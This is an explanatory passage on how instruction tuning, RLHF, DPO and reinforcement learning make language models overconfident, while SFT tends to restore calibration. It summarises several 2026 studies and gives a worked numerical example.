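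A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right 70 per cent of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration. Yao and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern: released models gave their preferred option a median probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy, and in OLMo 2 the gap between the first and second choices grew at every stage.

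The formula for the optimum predicts overconfidence if the reward favours the answer that is already the model's most probable. Suppose a calibrated model gives its first choice 70 per cent probability, and the reward for that choice is 0.2 higher than for the only alternative. At β = 0.1, the probability of the first choice rises to 95 per cent, but that choice is still right only 70 per cent of the time. In principle, SFT on correct answers does not cause this overconfidence, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

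*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes and tests a theoretical prediction of this kind. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and DPO behaved much like reinforcement learning. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that SFT can restore calibration. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap slightly because accuracy improved.

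Reinforcement learning can also increase overconfidence without preference data. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised a measure of Qwen3-8B's overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. Results can also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but that using its confidence after reasoning was the most useful method tested for picking out reliable answers.
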